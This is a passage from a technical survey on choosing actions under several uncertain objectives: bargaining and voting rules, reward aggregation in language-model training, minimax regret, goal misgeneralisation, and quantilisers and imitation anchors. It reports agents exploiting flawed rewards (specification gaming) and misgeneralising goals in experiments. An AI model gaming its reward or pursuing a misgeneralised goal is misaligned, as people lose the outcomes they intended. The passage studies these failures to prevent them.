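N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

Each dᵢ is a disagreement point, the score that candidate i gives to what happens without a deal. If we set each dᵢ to that objective's worst score, −82, the gains for flights A to D are 0, 35, 58 and 64 by the speed objective and 64, 59, 26 and 0 by the price objective. B has the highest product of gains, 35 × 59 = 2,065, compared with 1,508 for C and 0 for A and D. Tripling one objective's scores triples every product, so B still wins.

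John Nash showed in 1950 that, when random mixtures are allowed, only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks an option if another is better for everyone, treats parties in symmetric positions equally, and ignores the scale of each party's scores. Its choice also stays the same when options it would not have chosen are removed, as long as the disagreement point doesn't change.

However, Peitler and Schlag point out that no objective satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms reproduces the rule's choices. Suppose only A and D are on sale. The product of the gains is 0 for each, but a coin toss between them gives an average gain of 32 by each objective, and 32 × 32 = 1,024. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both A and D. That makes some sense for two people, since each gets a chance to gain, but Alice is one person and will end up with either A or D.

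Alice's two objectives also have no natural disagreement point, which in a bargain between two people is what each gets if they walk away. If the assistant books nothing, Alice spends $0 and 0 hours. That scores 0 and beats every flight, because neither objective includes the value of the trip. The worst score among the available flights can be used instead, but it changes when the list of flights changes.

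| Rule | Four flights | Speed scores tripled | Flight E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | B | C | B |
| Sum after normalising range | B | B | C |
| Sum after normalising variance | B | B | C |
| Borda count | All tie | All tie | C and D tie |
| Nash bargaining from the worst scores | B | B | C |

### Voting among moral theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents with two voting methods, using ethical theories as the candidate objectives. Their grid worlds were based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Under a utilitarian theory, all harm counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under a deontological theory, only harm that the agent causes counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. Each theory has a credence, the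 probability that it is right.

A credence-weighted sum has the same problem with units. When the researchers changed the deontological score for diverting from −1 to −10, the theory's ranking of the options stayed the same, but the agent's choices changed. They wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its scale.

In Nash voting, which uses Nash's idea of equilibrium rather than his bargaining rule, each theory is represented by a learner with a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. Each learner's votes are weighted by the credence of its theory. In a single trolley problem, the learners cast all their votes for their favourite action, so the theory with more credence always won, whether the trolley threatened 2 people or 10. When the learners had to spread one budget over two problems, they saved some votes and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

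Nash voting was also poor at finding compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores for these options were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Diverting is a sensible compromise when X is large and the credences are similar, but the agent almost never chose it. A similar vote on our flights would probably lead to A or D rather than B or C.

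Variance voting replaces these tactics with a formula. The agent chooses the action a that maximises:

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value it gives the action, and μᵢ(s) is its average value over the available actions. σᵢ measures how much those values vary in a typical state. Because σᵢ is an average over many states, a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake. This method responded to the stakes and found the compromise.

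But it has the same weakness as the normalised sums. The researchers added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the deontological one. No theory favoured it and the agent never chose it, but it greatly increased the utilitarian σ, which weakened that theory's influence on the other choices. In many cases, the agent stopped diverting the trolley. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, the credences are equal, and X, the number of people on the track, varies evenly from 1 to 10. By the formula, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6. With the doomsday action, X would have to be above 32. Deleting the doomsday action solves this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to deal with more complicated ones.

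They also considered picking a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and acting on it. This doesn't allow compromise between theories either, and it is dangerous when repeated. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet, an agent that makes enough decisions this way will eventually do it.

Some voting systems also change their result when we split one theory into two. Suppose a theory's credence sets its budget, and its votes equal the square root of what it spends. A theory with 60% credence then gets 0.77 votes and beats one with 40%, which gets 0.63. But if we split the 40% theory into two 20% versions that agree on this decision, they get 0.45 votes each and win with 0.89 in total. Scaling the votes by credence, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, avoids this.

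The researchers ran each experiment once, in tiny worlds with hand-written scores. The results illustrate how these rules fail but not how often they would fail in practice.

### When the voters are specifications

Much of the case for these rules is that they treat people fairly, but there is no reason to be fair to a mistaken reading of Alice's wishes. Choosing among possible readings is usually closer to what Alamdari and colleagues describe as a vote in which each ballot is a noisy estimate of a single truth, so the goal is accuracy rather than fairness.

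This gives the sum a simpler justification than Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose that one of the two objectives is right, that the speed objective has probability p, and that both use the same units. The expected value of a flight is then:

p × (speed score) + (1 − p) × (price score)

This is a weighted sum whose weights are probabilities. With the scores in the table, the assistant should book A if p is below 12.5%, B if it is between 12.5% and 59%, C if it is between 59% and 81%, and D if it is above 81%. Equal weights make sense only if the objectives are equally likely to be right.

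Choosing units for Alice's objectives also requires knowing how much a bad flight would matter to her if she mainly cares about speed, compared with how much it would matter if she mainly cares about price. Range normalisation assumes that the gap between the best and worst flight matters equally in both cases. Between two people, we might defend that assumption as giving each an equal say, but for Alice it is a factual claim, which could be false if she hates long flights but only mildly dislikes spending money. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers could ask people for a common scale, or infer one from what those people recommend when they are unsure.

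Pareto indifference is also less convincing here. When two people are both indifferent, there may be nothing more to consider, but two specifications can omit the same consideration. Neither objective accounts for whether a flight is overnight, so each scores a day flight and a night flight equally if they match on price and length. Harsanyi's theorem then requires the combined objective to score them equally too, although Alice may care a great deal about the difference.

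The warehouse experiment measured how evenly each rule divided the benefits, not whether the rule could recover a hidden true reward, so we can't use its results to choose a rule for Alice.

### Adding rewards in language model training

Developers of language models often train on several automatic rewards at once, such as whether an answer is correct, short and in the right format. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt. It adds up the rewards for each answer and computes an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

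advantage = (total reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that normalising rewards after adding them loses information. Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is worth 0 or 1. If one answer gets a total of 0 and the other gets 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer gets 2 instead, the advantages are the same, although it now satisfies both goals. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding, much like variance normalisation for the flights, so the advantages in the second case become −1.41 and 1.41.

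Liu and colleagues compared GDPO and GRPO on several tasks. In one, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools. With GDPO, average accuracy was 32.8% and the model used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases, but the model trained that way never learned the required format.

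Adding rewards can also fail when their scales differ. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a score between 0 and 1, based on voting among groups of answers, with a measure of the model's own certainty whose size depends on its vocabulary. When the researchers added these before normalising, the certainty measure had roughly ten times as much effect on training as the voting score, which had almost none, and accuracy fell. They fixed this by normalising each reward separately.

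In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) change only the denominator of the advantage. They show that a reward with large values can dominate this denominator. In their three-reward example, one reward accounts for 91% of the total variance, although it is only weakly correlated with the others. CorrGRPO replaces the variance with the sum of the correlations between the rewards, so each reward counts equally in the denominator.

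In coding tests, CorrGRPO had the highest average score at all four model sizes. The largest model passed all the tests on 24.1% of the problems in the main dataset when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. GDPO's average was close to GRPO's for the three smaller models, so normalising each reward separately doesn't reliably improve results. CorrGRPO leaves the sum in the numerator unchanged, so it doesn't solve the problem of common units. It changes how strongly the model learns from a group of answers, but not which answers it favours. The researchers still chose the weights on their seven coding rewards by hand, from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test.

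Even when objectives are on a common scale, their weights may not set the priorities that developers want. Liu and colleagues trained a larger model to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens (units of text). The model learned to keep its answers short first, because that was easier than getting them right. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

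Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On one set of competition problems, the model's accuracy was 55.4% before this training. It fell to 53.1% with GDPO and the ordinary length reward, but rose to 57.7% when length counted only for correct answers. The share of answers over the limit increased from 0.2% to 12.3%. The combined reward is no longer a weighted sum of the original rewards, because the value of a short answer depends on whether it is correct.

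The right weights may also change during training. *SAW* (2026) gave correctness and format equal weight when training a model to use tools, and found that the correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward kept changing. It proposes adjusting the weights during training. As with Armstrong's proposal, the result then depends partly on when we measure each reward.

Other researchers replace the sum altogether. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe work at Carnegie Mellon University on weighted power means:

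M(x) = (w₁u₁(x)ᵖ + … + wₙuₙ(x)ᵖ)^(1/p)

The scores must be positive, and the weights must add up to 1. Setting p to 1 gives the weighted sum. As p approaches 0, the rule becomes a weighted product like Nash bargaining, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. These rules normally require retraining whenever somebody changes p or the weights. Shapira and colleagues reduce the computation by breaking the problem into a series of weighted sums. They also have a version that combines policies already trained for each objective and needs almost no further training.

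The power mean still needs scores on a common scale, and somebody has to choose p. The same group is therefore developing algorithms that produce a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for each of a wide range of rules. People can then compare how the policies behave before choosing a rule.

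## Guarding against the worst case with maximin and regret

Which flight Alice's assistant should book, B or C, depends on whether the speed objective is more than 59% likely to be right. We can't tell from anything she has said or done whether that probability is 50% or 70%, and if we make up a number, we are choosing her flight by guesswork. Instead, we can assign no probabilities and have the assistant book a flight that does tolerably well under every candidate objective.

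The guarantee holds whichever candidate is right, so nobody has to decide how far to trust Alice's remarks over her bookings. Duplicate candidates don't change it either. If the assistant lists the speed objective twice under different names, it counts double in an equally weighted sum or a Borda count, but the worst case stays the same. When a mistake is hard to undo, avoiding a very bad result may matter more than a slightly better average.

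### Two meanings of "worst"

Maximin judges each option by its lowest score under any candidate, and picks the option whose lowest score is highest:

choose x to maximise minᵢ uᵢ(x)

The lowest scores for flights A to D are −82, −47, −56 and −82, so the assistant books B.

This rule has a problem because it compares scores from different objectives directly. Suppose we subtract 100 from every score in the price objective. That objective still ranks the flights in the same order, with the same gaps between their scores. But each flight's lowest score now comes from the price objective (−118, −123, −156 and −182), so the assistant books A and the speed objective has no influence.

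Regret avoids this problem by comparing each option with the best one available under the same objective:

Rᵢ(x) = (highest uᵢ of any option) − uᵢ(x)

Minimax regret then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

choose x to minimise maxᵢ Rᵢ(x)

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this criterion in the 1950s. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes it as a common rule for decisions under strict uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to use, and notes that researchers only later applied it to uncertainty about what a user wants. (Some imitation methods measure the shortfall from a demonstrator's performance instead of from the best possible.)

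| Flight | Regret if speed is right | Regret if price is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| B | 29 | 5 | 29 |
| C | 6 | 38 | 38 |
| D | 0 | 64 | 64 |

The assistant books B again, and subtracting 100 from every flight's score on one objective changes nothing, because the best flight's score falls by 100 too. Units still matter. If we triple the speed scores, B's largest regret rises to 87 while C's stays at 38, so the assistant switches to C, as it also does under maximin.

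Adding the overpriced flight E does not change either rule's choice, since E is never the best flight or the best compromise. But if we normalise each objective's range to fix the units, adding E changes the minimax regret choice to C, as it did for the normalised sum.

The assistant can also lower its largest average regret by choosing at random. If it books B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7, its average regret is 19.1 under either objective. But Alice takes only one flight, so the actual regret could still be 29 or 38.

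### Planning with an incomplete reward

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, applies minimax regret to an agent that acts over many steps. The method starts from a set of possible rewards, R, instead of a short list. Each thing we learn about the user adds a limit, such as "this state is worth between 2 and 5 points", and R contains every reward within those limits.

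Let f be a list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected reward is then r·f, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is:

min over f of [ max over g and over r in R of (r·g − r·f) ]

We can think of this as a game. The planner picks a policy f, and an adversary then picks the reward r and the rival policy g that make f look worst. The computation alternates between the two players:

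1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the adversary's replies so far.
2. Find the reward and rival policy that give this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is larger than the planner had allowed for, add the new reply to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

Finding the adversary's best reply is slow, and Xu and Mannor (2009) showed that the whole problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) speed up this search by considering only policies that are optimal for some reward in R, because the adversary never needs any others. This is also why flight E has no effect on regret. On small random problems, their method took about a tenth as long as the 2009 version.

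The number of such policies depends mainly on how many separate quantities, or dimensions, the reward contains. With two dimensions, the average rose only from about 3 to 11 as the number of states grew from 4 to 64. With eight dimensions and 64 states, there were about 6,100, and finding them took over 22 hours on average. A small subset often gives a close approximation. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove policies from this subset as they learn more about the user.

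### Questions that reduce regret

A worst-case regret of 29 also means that learning more about Alice could improve the assistant's choice by at most 29 points. If the trouble of asking her outweighs that gain, the assistant can stop asking. Maximin doesn't provide such a limit, because B's lowest score of −47 doesn't show whether any other flight would have been better.

Regan and Boutilier use the current solution to choose yes-or-no questions about whether some part of the reward is above a given value. Each answer removes part of R. In their tests, regret fell quickly, and the method found provably optimal policies with little information about the reward.

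In the flight example, suppose Alice's weights are −d on dollars and −(10 − d) on hours, with d anywhere between 1 and 9. The speed objective is d = 1 and the price objective is d = 9. A flight's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so the table above still applies. The assistant asks whether a dollar matters to her at least as much as an hour. If she says yes, d is between 5 and 9, and B's largest regret is 5. If she says no, C's largest regret is 6. This question cuts the worst-case regret from 29 to at most 6, even though half of the possible weights remain.

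In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) extend the approach to rewards that are sums of separate parts, as many rewards are. They test it on managing computer resources and on assistive technology.

### Learning the weights instead

Regret that is low for one set of options may be high for another. If every flight cost ten times as much and took ten times as long, the same answer from Alice would leave B with a largest regret of 50 instead of 5. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore try to learn people's weights accurately enough to use them for any set of options. They want to apply the weights to heart transplant policy, where medical practice and the supply of donors keep changing.

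They also show how the two aims are related. If the options include every possible balance of the objectives, on a scale where each balance and each set of weights is a list of numbers of length 1, then:

largest regret = ½ × (distance from the chosen weights to the farthest weights still possible)²

Learning the weights to within 0.05 is then equivalent to reducing the largest regret to 0.00125. This is much more demanding than finding a good choice among four flights.

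In simulations with six objectives, their method learned the weights to a given accuracy with fewer questions than an older method based on minimax regret. The simulations tested learning the weights, so they don't show that the regret method is slower at finding one good policy.

Zilberstein and colleagues then asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the American heart transplant system, such as more years of life gained against fewer transplants for disadvantaged patients. Learning each person's weights took between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80% when answers that were "too close to call" were excluded.

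The researchers averaged these weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise value under the averaged weights. In a simulation using historical data, the policy achieved 95% of the value achievable with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years reached 92%, so much of the improvement didn't require the full set of weights. The researchers calculated all three percentages using the learned weights, so the results can't show whether those weights are right.

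### Choosing the environment instead of the reward

Regret can also help when the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

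*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary that chooses mazes instead of rewards. The paper compares training against this adversary with ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Its theorems scale total reward from 0 to 1 and assume that training finds a policy within a small distance ε of the best possible.

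Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals require different behaviour. If ordinary training stops within ε of the optimum and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this policy.

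Minimax regret rules this out, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret once the adversary moves the cheese. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its score under the true goal is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available mazes. This guarantee holds because the policy can see which maze it is in, so the ideal policy has no regret in any of them.

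Maximising the worst-case reward does not give the same protection when even the best policy does badly in some mazes. If the cheese is unreachable in one of them, every policy scores 0 there, so the worst-case reward can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed.

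Ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to be revealing in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most advanced method, when given the exact best score for each maze, performed well in all three tasks even when only one training maze in 100,000 was revealing.

In practice, the trainer has to estimate the best possible score. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the key task, because chests were rare in the revealing mazes and the system seldom discovered how high it could score there. If training contained no revealing mazes, the methods failed unless the adversary could create some.

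The guarantee also requires a reliable reward for the true goal in these unusual mazes, and we have no such reward for Alice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare cases.

### Softer versions of maximin

Strict maximin ranks options only by their worst objective, so it can favor a small improvement there even when it means large losses on the others. Researchers who train agents on several objectives have tried less strict versions. Vamplew and colleagues set a threshold for a safety objective, which the agent tries to reach before doing as well as it can at its task.

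Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, replace the threshold with a smooth curve. They transform each objective's score x and then add the results. Their most successful curve is:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

A gain of 3 points adds 1.4 to the total, but a loss of 3 points subtracts 19.1. The agent therefore tries hard to avoid a large loss on any objective, while still giving some weight to gains.

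The effect of the curve depends on the units of the scores. If we divide both scores by ten, the loss counts only 1.3 times as much as the gain, so the rule is close to a plain sum. With scores as large as those in the flight table, the rule behaves almost exactly like maximin.

Smith and colleagues tested this in four small grid worlds, including one where the agent could drop and break bottles. They multiplied either the task reward or the safety reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. All the methods eventually performed about equally well, so the comparison focused on mistakes made while learning. In the breakable-bottles task, the smooth curve averaged 5.6 during learning and the threshold method averaged 2.6. But when the safety reward was multiplied by 100, the smooth curve scored −4.3 and the threshold method scored −0.2. No method was best overall, although the smooth curve performed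 well when the task reward was rescaled.

### One absurd candidate

Rules that ignore probabilities give an absurd candidate as much weight as a sensible one. Suppose the assistant can't quite rule out that Alice loves flying and gets 20 points from every hour in the air. Under this objective, the regrets for A to D are 0, 80, 140 and 160. B's largest regret is now 80, while A's is still 64, so an assistant that minimizes its largest regret books A, the nine-hour flight. Maximin still picks B here, but it would also switch to A if we subtracted 300 from the new objective's scores.

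An obvious fix is to remove very unlikely candidates from the list before choosing. However, deciding which candidates are too unlikely to keep brings probabilities back in a crude form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did something similar when they planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior, since a very unlikely reward will rarely be in the sample. Trimming the list also removes protection against unlikely candidates that happen to be right.

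A less abrupt option is to limit the average regret in the worst few per cent of cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Suppose the speed objective has a probability of 50%, the price objective 49% and the love of flying 1%. In the worst 5% of cases for B, the regret is 80 for one percentage point and 29 for the other four:

(1 × 80 + 4 × 29) / 5 = 39.2

The same average is 64 for A, 58.4 for C and 83.2 for D, so the assistant chooses B again. If we looked only at the worst 1%, it would choose A, as it would under minimax regret. If we averaged over all cases, we would again be weighting the objectives by their probabilities.

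This needs probabilities too, but they can be rough. With speed still at 50% and the worst 5% as the limit, the assistant books B as long as the love of flying has a probability below about 3.4%, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 1% or 0.01%. Delage and Mannor proposed a related rule for planning with uncertain rewards. It maximises the value that a policy reaches with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but unlike the average, it ignores how bad the remaining 5% of cases are.

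### When nothing is acceptable

Even without absurd candidates, a wide set may leave no option that is acceptable under every candidate. Smith and colleagues call this "decision paralysis". With dozens of objectives, almost any action will make at least one of them worse, so doing nothing looks best. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the cautious rule blocks an action that a plain sum would have favored and no other usable plan remains.

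*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a precise example in which a language model produces several answers to a prompt and a learner has to pick an acceptable one. Each answer is either acceptable or not. The cautious learner keeps every reward that fits its training data and under which at least one of the new answers is acceptable. It then picks an answer that is acceptable under all of these rewards.

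This works well when the possible answers have a known order and every answer up to some unknown cut-off is acceptable. At least one of the answers produced is acceptable, so the earliest of them must be too.

It also fails in a case with only two possible answers. On every prompt except one, the first answer is acceptable and the second may not be. On the exception, the roles are reversed, and the learner doesn't know which prompt that is. When the learner sees a new prompt, some of the remaining rewards reject the first answer and others reject the second, so it can't accept either. Minimax regret doesn't help, since each answer has a largest regret of 1. Yet a learner that picked the first answer every time would be wrong on at most one prompt.

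Worst-case reasoning misses this because it considers each prompt separately and ignores how rarely the bad case can occur. Hanneke and colleagues instead train a learner to compare answers in pairs and pick the one that wins the most comparisons. They prove exactly which sets of rewards are learnable this way, assuming the true reward is in the set.

### When the true objective is missing

Minimax regret also needs that assumption. Neither of Alice's objectives covers overnight flights. If she cares about speed, but B flies overnight and she would give up 100 points to avoid that, her regret is 129, not the calculated maximum of 29. The assistant can't detect this from its calculations, and trimming the list or averaging over the worst cases can't add the missing objective.

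Asking questions can also remove the person's true preferences from the set. Suppose Alice cares about speed, but her friends are listening, so she says that a dollar matters more than an hour. The assistant books B and concludes that she could be at most 5 points better off with another flight. Her actual regret is 29, the same as before it asked. Zilberstein and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing each answer to be wrong by a small margin, which protects against mistakes on close comparisons but not against an answer meant to impress.

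## Using imitation as an anchor

Alice's past bookings may protect her from the overnight flight that neither of her objectives covers. If she has never booked an overnight flight, an assistant that copies her habits won't book one either, even though nobody has told it why she avoids them.

Earlier methods used bookings like these to infer what Alice wants. An imitator skips that step and learns only what people do in each situation. The learned behavior is a reference policy that a second system can stay close to while pursuing a reward.

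Rewards and imitation tend to fail in different situations. A written reward is least reliable for behaviour its designer never thought about, while an imitator stays close to ordinary behaviour but copies people's mistakes. If the system uses the reward only to choose among things people already do, it relies on the reward where somebody has probably checked it, and nobody has to list what the reward leaves out.

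*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) writes the true value of an action as U(a) + I(a), where U is the written reward and I is everything it omits. A good teacher may leave something out of the written reward, but must then get it right in the demonstrations. Carey therefore assumes that, averaged over what people do, the omissions lower the true value by at most some amount k.

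### Doing at least as well as the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat learning from a demonstrator as a game. The system picks a policy π, and an opponent then picks the reward weights w that make π look worst next to the demonstrator:

max over π of [ min over w of (w·μ(π) − w·μ_E) ]

Here μ(π) stands for the policy's feature expectations and μ_E for the demonstrator's. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. This game compares a policy with what the demonstrator achieved, whereas minimax regret compares it with the best possible policy.

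Suppose the travel agent at Alice's office books flight A half the time and flight D the other half, which averages $5 and 5 hours. An assistant that books B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7 averages about $3.71 and 3.71 hours. This improves on the agent by about 1.29 whatever weights the opponent picks, and no other mix of the four flights guarantees a larger improvement.

The guaranteed gain is never negative. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the result is the same whichever player goes first. If the opponent fixes the weights first, the system can choose the best policy for those weights, which must be at least as good as the demonstrator's.

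To find the policy, the system:

1. Gives every feature equal weight.
2. Finds the best policy for the current weights.
3. Shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator.
4. Repeats steps 2 and 3, and finally picks one of the policies it has found at random.

Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which only matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, produced a policy with the same collision rate. The game produced one that drove at the same speed but had only 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The earlier method copied this behavior too, but the game produced a policy that drove at medium speed and did neither.

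That policy had the same results as one the game produced with no demonstrator. It drove well because the designers had told the system in advance that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. If a designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, she can list both the feature and its negative. But if she does this for every feature, the guaranteed gain falls to zero and the system just imitates the demonstrator.

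The comparison also covers only the listed features, so the assistant could switch from the agent's flights to an overnight flight with no measured loss.

### Limiting losses when the reward is uncertain

The opponent in this game can pick any weights, however unlikely. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior over rewards to restrain it. Let X be the policy's expected reward minus the demonstrator's. Since nobody knows the true reward, X varies across the posterior, and the method maximises:

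λ × (average of X) + (1 − λ) × (average of X in the worst few per cent of cases)

The second average is the conditional value at risk from the flight example, applied here to gains over the demonstrator. λ sets the weight on the average case.

Suppose the speed objective has a 70% probability of being right and the price objective 30%. The travel agent's bookings score −50 on average by either objective. Compared with those bookings, B gains 3 points if speed is right and 27 if price is right, while C gains 26 if speed is right and loses 6 if price is right. On average, B gains 10.2 and C gains 16.4. In the worst 5% of cases, B still gains 3 but C loses 6. An assistant that must book a single flight therefore chooses C if λ is above about 0.59, and B otherwise.

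To solve larger problems, the method draws a sample of rewards from the posterior. It then uses the fact that the worst-case average equals the largest value, over all thresholds σ, of:

σ − (average of max(σ − X, 0)) / (1 − α)

With α at 0.95, this gives the average of the worst 5% of cases. The formula turns the search for a policy into a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

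The right λ depends on the task. Brown, Niekum and Petrik contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should weigh the bad cases heavily, but a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do little harm. Even a car can be too cautious, for example if it never merges onto a busy highway.

They report better average and worst-case results than earlier methods that either ignored risk or considered only the worst case. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) develops a reinforcement learning version, which did much better than other imitation methods when there were too few demonstrations to determine the reward. Both versions depend on a roughly accurate posterior.

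### Choosing from the best of what people do

A quantiliser needs only one reward and an imitator, without a posterior or a list of features. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser ranks the actions people might take by their expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

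Let D(a) be the probability that the imitator takes action a. If the quantiliser keeps only the top tenth of this distribution, each remaining action becomes ten times as likely. In general, its probability Q(a) of taking an action is at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that the reward leaves out. As long as c is never negative:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantiliser's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of imitation. This holds for every c, so the bound doesn't depend on knowing which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. If one in 10,000 of the imitator's actions is a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes a disaster at most once in 1,000 actions. With q = 0.01 the limit is once in 100, and with q = 0.0001 every action could be a disaster.

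No other method guarantees a better trade-off between reward and this kind of risk. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as people do, all of the hidden harm could lie in that action. A system that stays within that limit gets the most reward by making the best actions as likely as the limit allows and dropping the rest, as a quantiliser does.

Suppose the rewards of the imitator's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the hidden cost of imitation averages 2 points. The guaranteed value is the average reward minus the largest possible hidden cost:

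| q | Average reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

The best q here is 0.2. If the hidden harm from imitation averaged 50 points or more, the best q would be 1, which is plain imitation. But we can't calculate the best q without estimating that harm, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to do so.

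The guarantee also needs a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose ordinary actions often do a lot of good or harm that the reward doesn't cover, and the two cancel out on average. A quantiliser may then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this assumption the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have large, complicated effects later on.

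Repeated use also weakens the bound. With q at 0.1, a particular sequence of three actions can be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under imitation. A system could instead rank whole sequences and choose once, which would keep the factor at 10. But it would then need to imitate whole plans well, which is harder to learn than imitating single steps.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but was rewarded for how far right it was. A hopping robot had to move forward, but was rewarded for how far it leaned. A pinball player could raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. In all three tasks, the agents that maximised the reward exploited these flaws, and the quantilisers got better true scores.

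Quantilisers compared less favourably with imitation. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 clearly beat the imitator in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey's quantilisers learned by copying the highest-scoring demonstrations, so they had little to learn from when q was small. For example, the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games.

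### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models usually discourage departures from the reference policy with a penalty instead of a strict limit. The reference policy is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning, after it had learned to imitate human text and examples of good answers. Training then maximises:

average reward − κ × Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

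The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much more likely the new policy π makes its own answers y than the reference policy π_ref did, on a logarithmic scale. κ sets the strength of the penalty. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

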